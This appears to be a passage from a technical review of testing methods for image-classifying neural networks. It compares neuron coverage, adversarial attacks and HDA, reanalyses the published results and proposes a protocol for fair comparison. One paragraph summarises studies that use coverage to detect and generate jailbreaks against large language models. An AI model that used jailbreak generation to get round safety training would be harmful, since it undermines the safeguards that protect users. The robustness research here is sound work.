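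Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared variety and coverage on six combinations of network and dataset. For each combination, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They computed the variety, coverage and number of faults of each set, and looked for significant positive rank correlations.

| Pair of measures | Correlations tested | Positive and significant |
|---|---|---|
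| Geometric diversity and faults | 30 | 30 |
| Standard deviation and faults | 30 | 10 |
| Seven coverage criteria and faults | 210 | 18 |
| Seven coverage criteria and geometric diversity | 175 | 13 |

Chance alone would produce about five positive results among the 210 and four among the 175, so coverage is somewhat related to faults and variety, but too weakly to replace measuring either one.

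Coverage may be better at distinguishing very narrow sets from broad ones. Images of the same digit activate many of the same neurons, so a set of 7s should cover less than a set of all ten digits. Random samples of 100 images don't differ in this way, because they almost always contain every class.

The correlations for geometric diversity are significant in all 30 settings, but for four of the six networks they are only between 0.25 and 0.39, so diversity accounts for at most 15% of the variation in the ranks. The consistency is also surprising, because with 60 sets per setting, a true correlation of about 0.31 should miss significance roughly a third of the time. An independent replication would be valuable.

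Geometric diversity had another advantage, because the fault clusters come from the same VGG-16 features it uses. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked part of this problem by clustering all the test pictures, including those the network got right. On two networks, sets that reached more of these clusters did not contain more faults. The result is therefore less likely to reflect only the clustering, but defining faults from another network's features would be a better test. When they measured the share of mistakes instead of faults, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with it.

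The networks were also unusually inaccurate. The two for MNIST classified 84.5% and 87.9% of the test digits correctly, whereas the network of Mądry and colleagues reached 98.8%. A more accurate network makes fewer mistakes, and they are probably stranger.

### Raising coverage during an attack

The study by Harel-Canada and colleagues bears more directly on AEs, because they deliberately raised coverage and examined how the tests changed. They added a term to the PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks that favours even activity within a layer, measured by the KL divergence between the layer's activations and a uniform distribution. For instance, if four neurons supply 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of a layer's activity, the divergence is 0.45, and it falls to zero when each supplies 25%. A weight between 0 and 100,000 controls how much this term counts relative to the attack's usual goals.

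They attacked eight networks: four for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and two for steering a car. Every suite started with 100 pictures divided equally among the classes. They produced 2,095 suites by varying the weight, the targeted layer, PGD's radius and Carlini-Wagner's confidence setting. At a threshold of 0.2, the extra term raised neuron coverage by an average of 17% of its original value.

They then computed the correlation between coverage and a measure of quality for each combination of network, attack and coverage threshold. With four thresholds, this gave 64 results. Naturalness also has 64 results, because they left out the MNIST networks but used two metrics. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

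| Quality | How they measured it | Strong and positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | Share of the suite that the network misclassifies | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | Inception Score and FID | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Class balance | Pielou's evenness of the predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

For defect detection, changing the threshold could reverse the sign of the correlation. On a ten-layer MNIST network under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the correlation for the same pictures was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at 0.2. Eight of the 64 correlations have no numerical value.

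The study's average share of misclassified pictures is a simpler figure and more useful to a tester. It was 65% without the extra term, 53% with a weight of 1, and 35% with a weight of 100,000. Some drop is expected because the term gives the search a second goal that doesn't reward wrong answers. DeepXplore's coverage term had a similar but smaller effect. These results are a good reason to leave the coverage term out when looking for AEs, but they don't prove that coverage itself is harmful. A term that rewarded bluer pictures, for example, would probably weaken the attack too.

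The finding on naturalness depends on the attack. Carlini-Wagner has no fixed radius, so it can satisfy the coverage term by changing the picture more, and larger changes look worse. PGD can't do this, and Harel-Canada and colleagues report that more than half of PGD's naturalness results were not statistically significant. Coverage is therefore less likely to make pictures look unnatural when the tester keeps to a small norm ball. Both metrics are also unreliable for suites of only 100 noisy pictures.

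Their conclusion that raising coverage biases the predictions towards a few classes fits the correlations poorly. Of the 64 correlations, 21 were negative, four have no value and 39 were positive, although most of those were weak. The average was positive for both attacks at every threshold. This doesn't show that coverage improves balance, because each suite started out balanced. A weaker attack leaves more pictures with their correct labels, so it also tends to leave the predictions more even.

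A separate experiment gives better evidence of bias. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the coverage of 100 test digits from each class at ten thresholds. The 8s usually activated the most neurons and the 6s the fewest. They then altered 300 correctly classified digits, 30 per class, to raise coverage. Neuron coverage rose by about 40%, and 45% of the predictions became "8". In effect, the easiest way to activate more neurons was to make the network more likely to classify a digit as an 8.

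The reported evenness of 0.26 for this suite can't be right. If 45% of the predictions are "8", evenness must lie between 0.30, when all the others fall in a single class, and 0.82, when they are spread equally over the other nine. The skew towards 8 doesn't depend on the evenness figure. *NCCR* (2025) also found that pictures of the same class produce very similar outputs from the same neurons, and calls it unreasonable to raise neuron coverage blindly.

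### How far the criticism reaches

Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and don't claim that neuron coverage is useless. Their test was also hard to pass. On one CIFAR-10 network under Carlini-Wagner, coverage had correlations of 0.57 to 0.59 with defect detection at three of the four thresholds, but these count only as moderate. In other cases coverage barely changed, so a correlation means very little. One network started at 96.46% coverage at a threshold of 0, and the extra term never raised that by more than 0.06% of its value. Each correlation also pools test suites with different radii or confidence settings, which can affect both coverage and attack success.

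The researchers' own method of raising coverage might have caused these results, so they repeated the analysis on pictures from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a coverage-guided tool for driving networks. Coverage had no strong positive correlation with any of the three qualities in DeepXplore's pictures, and had one only with class balance in DeepTest's. Both tools had turned many road scenes completely white but kept the original steering angle as the correct answer.

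Another objection is that they tested only simple neuron coverage. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, had already looked at eight coverage measures, including ranges, top-k neurons and surprise. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it on the adversarial examples from each attack, which made 100 networks. They measured robustness with the CLEVER score, which estimates how large a change to the input must be to alter the label, and the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the outputs can change with the input.

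On the original test pictures, networks with higher neuron coverage had slightly lower CLEVER scores, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. The only positive correlation was a weak one, for strong-activation coverage on CIFAR-10. This part of the study compares different networks on the same pictures, so it shows that a tester can't judge a network's robustness from its coverage. It doesn't show whether a suite with higher coverage would test a single network better.

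In the second part, Dong and colleagues measured how much the adversarial examples raised coverage when added to the test set, and how much robustness changed after retraining. They found no positive correlation between the two for any coverage measure, and a negative one for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. They point out that fixing a bug leaves the rest of a program unchanged, whereas retraining can produce a rather different network. But all the adversarial examples came from attacks, so the study doesn't show whether tests from a coverage-guided tool would have given the same result.

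Defenders of coverage can also point to newer criteria. When Xie and colleagues masked the neuron outputs along the decision paths that their criterion counts, the prediction changed in 98.9% of cases on average, which shows that the paths affect the network's predictions. They report that their path coverage can distinguish test sets of equal size with different numbers of natural errors, and that it rises with class balance. Simple neuron coverage failed to do either. However, these results come from the researchers who proposed the criterion, and a criterion that can identify a set with more errors may still be a poor guide for generating new ones.

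Yuan and colleagues claim similar advantages for NLC, which measures how the neurons in a layer vary together. They ranked test suites by assumed diversity and checked whether each criterion reproduced that order. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object that coverage and diversity differ, so the ranking can't serve as the correct answer. If the assumed order is right, NLC's success shows that it can measure variety, which would be useful, but not that a suite with a higher NLC finds more faults.

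### Coverage after an attack and coverage as a guide

Much of the positive evidence for coverage comes from adding adversarial examples to a test suite and finding that coverage goes up. Ma and colleagues reported this for their range-based measures in 2018. But the attack had found those examples without using coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* adds that adversarial examples turn up throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural images are sparse there. An attack can therefore reach many new sections of that space without exploring the network systematically.

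Research on large language models has begun to repeat this pattern. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found significant differences in neuron coverage between normal queries and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. It proposes using coverage to detect jailbreaks as they arrive, choose which tests to run first and generate new jailbreaks. The finding supports detection best, because detection only requires attacks to look different from normal queries. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (October 2026) reported that adversarial inputs increase a test suite's coverage significantly more than benign ones do. It treats whether coverage can guide a fuzzer to better tests as a separate question.

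FuzzInsight left out the comparison needed to tell whether coverage helps, which is a random run with the same seeds and time limit as the coverage-guided run. Coverage has helped if the guided run reaches more clusters of valid failures than the random run.

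## Running a fair comparison, with the 2023 experiment worked through

A comparison of two testing methods is fair if only the method differs between the runs. This is hard to arrange for the three families because their usual set-ups are so different. Attack-based tools take a few gradient steps from randomly chosen test pictures, fuzzers run for hours, and some distribution-aware tools choose their own seeds or discard part of their output. A tester who runs each tool as released changes all of these things at once, and can't tell which difference affected the results.

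### What to hold equal

The choice of seeds can matter more than the search. Suppose 4,500 of a network's 10,000 test pictures have an AE within r. A perfect search will find AEs for about 45 of 100 random pictures, but for all of the 100 weakest. Every method should therefore start from the same list of seeds. A tester can evaluate a rule for selecting seeds separately, by running every search once from a random list and once from a list the rule selected.

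The radius also has to match. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four tools with their default settings: DeepHunter, SINVAD, DeepFault and AdvGAN. DeepFault alters pictures to activate neurons it associates with earlier mistakes, and AdvGAN trains a generator to produce perturbations. On MNIST, DeepFault changed pictures by an average L2 distance of 0.13 and broke 1% of the seeds, while AdvGAN changed them by 3.83 and broke 99%. On CIFAR-10, DeepFault's average change was 7.85 and it broke 90%. Because the changes differ so much in size, these success rates don't show which tool searches better.

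A method that gets more attempts will also break more seeds. In the same study, DeepHunter broke 72% of the CIFAR-10 seeds, but the network misclassified only 6% of DeepHunter's pictures. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, 21 attempts per seed would be enough to reach 72%. AdvGAN's two percentages are equal on every dataset, presumably because it makes one picture per seed. For a fair comparison, a tester can limit all methods to the same number of network runs, or the same time, and record at several points how many seeds each has broken.

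Preparation time should have its own column in the results table. Mzoughi and colleagues report that SINVAD took 57.6 seconds per picture on MNIST, and they attribute most of that to training the VAE. But they timed each tool on only ten seeds. Over 1,000 seeds, the same training would add less than 0.6 seconds per seed.

Tuning is harder to equalise. A tool's default settings suit the networks on which its developers tried it, which may partly explain DeepFault's 1% on MNIST. A comparison is also unfair if researchers tune their own method and leave the others at their defaults. A tester can try the same number of settings for every method, using seeds that are left out of the final comparison.

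The comparison should also apply the same validity check to all methods, and none of them should have used that check in its search. Without a validity check, SINVAD would have won on ImageNet, where it had a success rate of 100% because it produced invalid pictures, some of them completely black. A check based on the training data can wrongly reject valid inputs, because, as Wang and colleagues argue in *DistXplore*, inputs outside the training distribution may also be valid.

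Finally, a fair comparison needs several trained networks per dataset, because two networks with the same design and training data can have different weaknesses if they start from different random weights. Mzoughi and colleagues used one network per dataset and ten separate groups of 100 correctly classified seeds, so their repetitions show how much the results depend on the seeds, but not how much they depend on training.

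### Five datasets, ten networks each

Huang and colleagues did train several. The 2023 version of their paper compares PGD, coverage-guided testing and HDA on five datasets, with a different type of network for each and ten trained copies of every network. Average test accuracy ranged from 88.3% on CIFAR-10 to 98.7% on MNIST. The methods had the same radius on each dataset and these settings:

- PGD took 10 steps of 2/255, or about 0.0078 per step.
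- The coverage-guided tester fuzzed with Gaussian noise for 100 iterations to raise simple neuron coverage.
- HDA's genetic algorithm used 1,000 pictures for up to 500 rounds, with a weight of 1 on image quality.

The 2023 experiment ran each search from 100 random seeds and from 100 seeds that HDA had selected for high density and vulnerability. Each cell below gives the AE proportion from random seeds, then the proportion from selected seeds.

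| Dataset | PGD | Coverage-guided | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.0002 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.15 → 0.49 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| SVHN | 0.95 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 0.14 | 0.84 → 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.15 → 0.45 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| CelebA | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.08 → 0.29 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

PGD and HDA both find adversarial examples (AEs) from nearly every seed on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, so their AE proportions are too close to rank them on those datasets. On MNIST, PGD finds more AEs than HDA from either list of seeds.

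The MNIST results also show why it was worth running every search from both seed lists. Using selected instead of random seeds raises PGD's score by 0.36 and HDA's by 0.47, whereas switching from HDA to PGD adds only 0.21 with random seeds and 0.11 with selected ones. If Huang and colleagues had run each method only in its usual set-up, they would have compared PGD's 0.42 with HDA's 0.68 and wrongly concluded that HDA was the better search method.

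The selected seeds helped the coverage-guided tester most in relative terms, tripling its score on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that HDA's seed ranking works regardless of which search method follows it.

On image quality and time, the results from random seeds were:

| Dataset | FID: PGD | FID: coverage | FID: HDA | Seconds: PGD | Seconds: coverage | Seconds: HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
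| MNIST | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 249 | 74 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 1,190 | 137 |
| SVHN | 107 | 101 | 91 | 10 | 4,417 | 154 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96 | 88 | 63 | 9 | 6,678 | 352 |
| CelebA | 88 | 86 | 59 | 9 | 972 | 191 |

HDA has the lowest FID on every dataset. PGD is by far the fastest, but it also has the highest prediction loss throughout. On MNIST its loss averages 6.4, compared with 1.1 for HDA.

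The times are only a rough guide. PGD took nine or ten seconds on each of the three colour datasets, although their networks and picture sizes differ, and about 0.04 seconds on the two grey ones. A fixed amount of extra time on the colour datasets would explain this, such as the time needed to run Inception to compute FID. Huang and colleagues computed FID only for colour pictures. If so, the true gap between PGD and HDA on CIFAR-10 is wider than the table's factor of 38. On Fashion-MNIST, HDA took about 3,900 times as long as PGD. Switching to selected seeds doubled HDA's time to 709 seconds on CIFAR-10 but more than halved it to 62 seconds on Fashion-MNIST.

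Counting network runs avoids these problems. For each seed, PGD made ten forward and ten backward passes, while HDA could run the network on up to 500,000 images. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, HDA's maximum equals about 16,700 ten-step PGD attacks on the same seed. Since HDA doesn't use gradients, it would be fairer to compare it with another black-box search, such as Square Attack, but Huang and colleagues didn't run one separately.

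### HDA's lead on adversarially trained networks

Huang and colleagues then repeated part of the comparison on networks that they had trained to resist PGD. They added FGSM and AutoAttack and left out the coverage-guided tester. The AE proportions were:

| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
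| SVHN | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| CelebA | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.97 |

They conclude that adversarial training affects HDA less than it affects the attacks. But this time HDA used only its selected seeds, and the attacks used only random ones. We can tell from the average density of the AEs, which on CIFAR-10 is 0.026 for HDA and 0.0028 for all three attacks. The attacks' density is close to the 0.0033 of random seeds in an earlier experiment.

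HDA also seems to have picked a new list of weak seeds for the adversarially trained networks, because Huang and colleagues attribute the changes in its density to changes in the networks' robustness. Adversarial training may protect most pictures but leave a minority vulnerable. A method that ranks the whole test set can choose its seeds from that minority, while randomly chosen seeds would mostly be protected pictures. HDA's 0.87 and PGD's 0.46 would then be measured on different pictures, and could differ even if the two searches were equally good.

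Seed choice probably accounts for much of HDA's lead. On ordinarily trained MNIST networks, it nearly doubled PGD's score. If the genetic algorithm explained the whole lead on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack would have to miss about half of the AEs that HDA can find within the same radius, which seems unlikely. Running PGD and AutoAttack from HDA's seeds on these networks would settle the question, and it would take little computation because both attacks need far less than HDA.

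The same confusion affects every comparison of density. On ordinarily trained MNIST networks, the average density is 0.0292 for HDA's AEs and 0.0293 for its seeds, compared with 0.0040 for PGD's AEs and 0.0034 for random seeds. The searches barely change a picture's density, so the differences mainly reflect the choice of seeds.

### PGD and the coverage-guided tester were weaker than they needed to be

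Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 0.078. The radius on MNIST is 0.1, so PGD couldn't reach the edge of the ball from the seed, let alone cross the ball from a random start. This may have weakened PGD in Huang and colleagues' results. From random seeds on ordinarily trained MNIST networks, AutoAttack reached an AE proportion of 0.79 and PGD only 0.42, barely more than FGSM's 0.41.

AutoAttack with random seeds even beat HDA with selected seeds on those networks, by 0.79 to 0.68. HDA's better seeds therefore didn't make up for its weaker search, at least on the one dataset where neither method succeeded almost every time.

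On the adversarially trained networks, FGSM broke more seeds than PGD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, which is a warning sign of a broken attack. PGD's short total distance could explain this on MNIST, and perhaps on Fashion-MNIST, where it also falls just short of the 0.08 radius. On CelebA the radius is 0.05, which PGD can reach, so distance can't explain the result. The difference there is only three percentage points and could come from using different random seeds for the two attacks.

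The coverage-guided baseline has a more basic problem, which is that it altered pictures using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. If Huang and colleagues added this noise on a 0-to-1 scale and then clipped it to the ball, it would change about 98% of the pixel values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by the limit of 0.03, up or down at random. Such noise is nearly as large as the ball allows, but the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel, as in the linear classifier of MNIST digits.

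The guidance could hardly have made up for this, because simple neuron coverage was close to its maximum, ending between 95% and 98% with random seeds. Selected seeds gave slightly lower coverage and a higher AE proportion on all five datasets. On SVHN, for example, coverage was 97% with random seeds and 92% with selected seeds, while AE proportion was 0.01 and 0.14 respectively.

Huang and colleagues write that their conclusion carries over to other attacks and coverage measures, since none of them accounts for the data distribution. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack on MNIST contradicts this for attacks. Mzoughi and colleagues' results with DeepHunter suggest that the choice of mutations matters a great deal for coverage-guided tools. DeepHunter broke 72% of the CIFAR-10 seeds in their study, compared with 15% for the noise fuzzer. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because DeepHunter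 can also change brightness and rotate or shift a picture, and the networks differed. Still, it would be wrong to treat 15% as typical of coverage-guided testing.

A gradient-based tool such as ADAPT would be a stronger comparison within a small ball around the original input. Like FuzzInsight, the experiment lacked an unguided run with the same mutations, so we can't tell whether coverage guidance helped.

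### Scoring HDA on what it minimises

HDA's clearest advantage is its low FID, but we should expect it to do well on this measure. Its search rewards low squared error, and small pixel changes usually lower FID too. Neither PGD nor the coverage-guided tester rewards smaller changes inside the ball.

The genetic algorithm contributes little to this result. When Huang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 to maximise prediction loss alone, its FID was 96.4, almost the same as PGD's 96.1. It was worse than PGD on SVHN (120 versus 107) and slightly better on CelebA (86 versus 88). The improvement comes from the image-quality term, which a tester could also add to a gradient attack.

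They also used FID to choose squared error for that term, then compared HDA with the other methods on the same metric, the same datasets and apparently the same networks. HDA's score therefore benefited from a selection step that PGD's did not. The effect is probably small next to the gap between 96 and 63, but using separate seeds for selection and comparison would have avoided it.

The MNIST figures have a bigger discrepancy. In the experiment used to choose the metric, the genetic algorithm with squared error had an FID of 0.67, only slightly better than PGD's 0.71. In the main comparison, HDA's FID was 0.09 from random seeds and 0.04 from selected ones. On SVHN, the FID was 105 in the first experiment and 91 in the main one. The settings or seeds may have changed between the two, but Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. For CIFAR-10 the experiments agree closely (66 in the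 first, 63 and 66 in the main one), so HDA's advantage there is more credible.

For coverage-guided testing, FID can't measure the quality of the AEs. The tester found almost no AEs on MNIST, yet its FID there is 0.80, so Huang and colleagues must have computed FID over all the generated pictures. A method could then score well by returning harmless pictures. FID also depends on the seeds, since switching to selected ones lowered PGD's FID on Fashion-MNIST from 2.9 to 1.4 with the same attack.

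The most informative comparison for HDA would be with the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner. For a fixed picture size, minimising the squared L2 distance is the same as minimising MSE, so the two methods have nearly the same goal. Carlini-Wagner uses gradients, while HDA has to rely on a large population of pictures. Matching Carlini-Wagner on the same seeds would be impressive for a black-box method. If HDA fell short, a tester with access to the network would have little reason to use the genetic algorithm. A simpler check is to reduce PGD's radius on CIFAR-10 until its FID equals HDA's, and see whether it still finds an adversarial example for every seed.

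### Filters and latent generators

Huang and colleagues also compared HDA with two other distribution-aware methods. The first, which they call out-of-distribution-aware testing (OODA), is the VAE filter of Dola and colleagues. The second, feature-only distribution-aware testing (FODA), draws random points from the latent space of HDA's VAE and decodes them. In the table, "valid" means a picture passed the VAE filter, and "distance" is the average distance from the seed.

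| Method | MNIST: valid | MNIST: distance | MNIST: FID | SVHN: valid | SVHN: distance | SVHN: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OODA | 22.5% | 0.92 | 3.46 | 11.3% | 0.81 | 125 |
| FODA | 98.5% | 0.56 | 0.16 | 100% | 0.25 | 112 |
| HDA | 99.3% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 100% | 0.03 | 91 |

HDA's distances are small because the experiment limited them. Its images had to stay within 0.1 of the seed on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN, while the other two methods had no limit and moved between 6 and 27 times as far. On SVHN, HDA's average distance was 0.029, almost the maximum allowed.

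The large distances do create a problem with the labels. In one published example, FODA started from a 7 and produced a picture that Huang and colleagues read as a 1. The network may therefore have classified many of the "AEs" from OODA and FODA correctly, as with SINVAD's redrawn digits. But this is a reason to limit the distance, and a tester could limit OODA in the same way by projecting its pictures back into the ball.

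OODA's validity is the strangest figure in the table. The published algorithm saves a picture only if it passes the VAE filter, so with the same filter the share of valid pictures should be 100%. Several mistakes could have lowered it:

- The evaluation may have included pictures that the algorithm would have discarded.
- The threshold may not have fitted. Huang and colleagues used the default from the released code, which Dola and colleagues had set for 28 × 28 digits, while their own digits were 32 × 32. The log of the reconstruction probability is a sum over pixels, so a change from 784 pixels to 1,024 shifts its scale.
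- The 22.5% may be a share of seeds. In Dola and colleagues' own MNIST runs, 191 of 800 attempts, or 24%, ended in a valid test.

The third explanation fits the MNIST number well, but the first two are just as possible. In any case, the 22.5% is poor evidence that OODA generates invalid pictures.

The settings weren't equal either, although Huang and colleagues gave PGD and OODA the same number of steps and the same step size. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which limits how far it can move in ten steps. OODA multiplies the step size by the gradient itself, so it can move much further, and its average distance was 0.92. OODA also had ten steps per seed instead of the 30 that Dola and colleagues allowed, and it kept the default weight on the VAE term, which Dola and colleagues had tuned. HDA benefited from settings that its developers had studied on these datasets.

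Dola and colleagues' own comparison with DeepXplore was better matched, because both versions also had the same step size and maximum number of steps.

### Choosing seeds by surprise or uncertainty

Huang and colleagues also compared HDA's seed ranking with random selection, with distance-based surprise (DSA), and with DeepGini, which ranks pictures higher when the network divides its probability between several classes. For each list of 100 seeds, they measured the density and estimated the share of the ball that the network misclassifies. The table gives the average logarithm of that share, so values closer to zero mean more vulnerable seeds.

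| Seeds | MNIST: density | MNIST: log share misclassified | CIFAR-10: density | CIFAR-10: log share misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0034 | −64.7 | 0.0033 | −13.8 |
| DSA | 0.0016 | −64.6 | 0.0018 | −14.3 |
| DeepGini | 0.0018 | −65.2 | 0.0018 | −14.8 |
| HDA | 0.0293 | −22.1 | 0.0397 | −2.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that DSA and DeepGini are even worse than random selection. This seems right for density, since both have about half the random value or less on all five datasets. For vulnerability, the differences from random selection are small and go in both directions. DSA's seeds, for instance, were slightly more vulnerable than random ones on MNIST and CelebA. Huang and colleagues also tested only HDA against each of the other methods, so they did not test DSA or DeepGini against random selection.

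DeepGini's failure to find weak seeds is surprising, because a picture that leaves the network undecided should be close to a decision boundary. HDA's indicator also favors outputs that are hard to separate from those of another class. An error in the ranking could explain the result, and so could the estimator, which can't go below −70. An average near −65 suggests that most of the MNIST seeds hit this floor, where they all get the same score.

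DSA and DeepGini also have a different purpose, which is to help testers decide which unlabelled pictures to check first by picking out those the network has probably misclassified already. An AE search starts from correctly classified seeds, so it excludes the pictures that these methods are best at finding. To test the methods fairly as seed rankings, a tester would remove the misclassified pictures, rank the rest with each method, and count the AEs that the same PGD attack finds from each list.

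### Significance tests and repeated entries

Huang and colleagues say that they used a paired t-test and that a p-value above 0.05 means the null hypothesis of equal averages is true. Neither statement holds up. The published values in the main comparison fit an unpaired test. For HDA and PGD on MNIST with random seeds, for example, an unpaired test on the two averages and standard deviations gives

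t = (0.208 − 0.422) / √((0.042² + 0.046²) / 10) = −10.9

which matches the published value. The distinction matters little for a difference this large, but it could change the result for the same pair with selected seeds, where p is 0.049.

Pairing can make a comparison much more sensitive. Suppose method A breaks 62 of 100 seeds and method B breaks 53. A test that ignores which seeds each method broke gives a p-value of about 0.20. Now suppose both broke the same 50 seeds, A alone broke 12 and B alone broke 3. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only 3.5% of the time.

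A high p-value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. On CelebA with random seeds, HDA's average AE proportion is 0.011 higher than PGD's (p = 0.33, 95% confidence interval −0.012 to 0.034). This is good evidence that the methods differ by no more than about four percentage points, which is a more useful conclusion than "no difference".

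On MNIST, all three comparisons in the table of attacks are significant, with HDA ahead of FGSM and PGD and behind AutoAttack. This conflicts with another claim in the text, that HDA and the attacks don't differ significantly in AE proportion on ordinarily trained networks.

Some entries are probably copying errors. For ordinarily trained CelebA networks, FGSM and PGD have the same AE proportion (0.989 ± 0.035), FID (88.401 ± 1.459) and density. Their figures also match exactly on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Two different attacks are very unlikely to agree to three decimal places in both the average and the spread of FID over ten networks. The CelebA figures for PGD also appear in the main comparison, so the FGSM figures are probably the copied ones. For CIFAR-10, we can't tell which attack the numbers belong to.

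AutoAttack's FID on adversarially trained networks is odd too. On MNIST it is 0.035, close to HDA's 0.029, whereas it was 0.795 on the ordinarily trained networks. AutoAttack failed on 95% of the MNIST seeds, and the code may have returned the original picture each time, which would lower FID. But FID does not drop in this way on the colour datasets, where AutoAttack also failed on about half of the seeds or more.

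### A protocol

The following design is for comparing searches within a norm ball. It keeps the best parts of the experiment, the ten networks per dataset and the two lists of seeds, and fixes the rest.

1. **Train the networks.** For each dataset, train at least ten ordinary and ten adversarially trained networks from different initial weights. Include a dataset and radius at which the strongest attack breaks between 20% and 80% of the seeds, because methods that all score 100% can't be ranked.

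2. **Fix the seeds.** For each network, draw 100 random pictures that it classifies correctly, and select another 100 with the ranking under test. Save both lists and run every search from both, including on the adversarially trained networks.

3. **Fix the ball.** Use the same norm and projection for every method, at three or more radii. Confirm the distance afterwards with a separate piece of code, which would have revealed at once that OODA had left the ball.

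4. **Choose strong opponents.** Include PGD with enough steps to cross the ball and several restarts, AutoAttack, Carlini-Wagner, Square Attack on its own, and a gradient-based coverage tool. For any fuzzer, add a run with the same mutations and no guidance.

5. **Tune every method equally.** Allow each the same number of trial settings on separate seeds and networks. Choose the settings by a rule written down in advance, such as the most seeds broken within the budget.

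6. **Count the budget in network runs.** Record which seeds each method has broken after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 runs, counting a gradient step as about three. At its full budget, HDA could need a billion runs for ten networks and two lists of 100 seeds, so a smaller group may have to do for the longest searches. Report running time and preparation time separately, without the time spent on computing metrics.

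7. **Keep one picture per seed.** Check its label and distance before counting it as an AE, and mark failed seeds as failures instead of returning the original. Compare visibility only on seeds that all the methods being compared have broken. Use at least one measure that no method optimised, such as LPIPS if the searches used squared error.

8. **Check validity independently.** Ask people to label a random sample of the AEs from each method without telling them which method made them. If a validator replaces some of this work, train it on different data from any model that guided a search, and test it against the human answers first.

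9. **Analyse the results in pairs.** For each network, compute the difference between two methods on the same seeds, then average over the networks and give a confidence interval. Decide beforehand how small a difference has to be before it stops mattering. With five datasets and several metrics, name the main comparison in advance, since one test in 20 will come out significant by chance.

10. **Publish the result for every seed.** A file that lists the network, seed, method, radius, number of runs, distance and final label would let readers repeat the tests and spot copied rows.

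Latent generators such as FODA need a separate comparison, because projecting their images into a small ball would remove the changes they are designed to make. A tester can fix the total time and the number of human judgements, then count the errors that people confirm as valid and correctly labelled. This comparison can also include PGD, as long as the tester counts at most one error per seed.

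A full run of this protocol takes a lot of computation, but a smaller experiment would remove much of the doubt about the 2023 results. Huang and colleagues published their code and networks, so someone could run 40-step PGD, AutoAttack and Carlini-Wagner on the 50 adversarially trained networks, starting from the seeds HDA selected. Each attack would use 5,000 seeds.

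## Comparing the methods by what retraining gains

Developers usually look for adversarial examples (AEs) to fix the network. One way to compare testing methods is therefore to retrain a network on what each method finds and measure how much the network improves.

Ordinary training adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to lower the average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss on the worst picture in the ball around each of them:

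minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max L(f_θ(x′), y) over |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r ]

Mądry and colleagues use PGD for the inner maximum. PGD attacks the current network in every round, so the AEs change as the network learns. Adversarial fine-tuning takes less computation. The tester collects AEs once, gives them the labels of their seeds, mixes them with the original data and trains the network a little longer. This works with AEs from any method, but the network may learn to handle those AEs and still fail on others.

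The three-pixel classifier shows that retraining can introduce new errors and leave others uncorrected. Suppose retraining can change only the constant, −0.8. PGD's picture scores −0.10, so raising the constant by 0.11 corrects it and every other picture in the ball. But pictures of the other class that used to score between −0.11 and 0 now get the wrong label. If retraining uses the weaker AE at t = 0.08, which scores −0.03, raising the constant by 0.04 is enough to correct it. This puts fewer pictures of the other class at risk, but the worst corner of the ball still scores −0.06 and remains misclassified.

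Real networks usually lose some accuracy on unaltered pictures too. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) found this loss (p = 0.002) whether the adversarial examples used for retraining came from gradient attacks or a coverage-guided tool. The loss can be small. In *RobOT*, retraining on adversarial examples from attacks lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points on MNIST and 1.7 on SVHN.

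### Global robustness

Huang and colleagues judge retraining by global robustness, the weighted sum that matters to a reliability engineer. The regions are norm balls, and local robustness is the chance of a correct label within one:

global robustness = Σ (probability of the ball) × (local robustness of the ball)

If 70% of inputs fall in a ball with a local robustness of 0.99 and 30% in one with 0.80, global robustness is 0.933.

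This requires too much computation, so their experiment uses an empirical version. They sample 10,000 validation pictures according to the estimated density, search for AEs around them on the ordinarily trained network, and report the share of these AEs that the retrained network classifies correctly.

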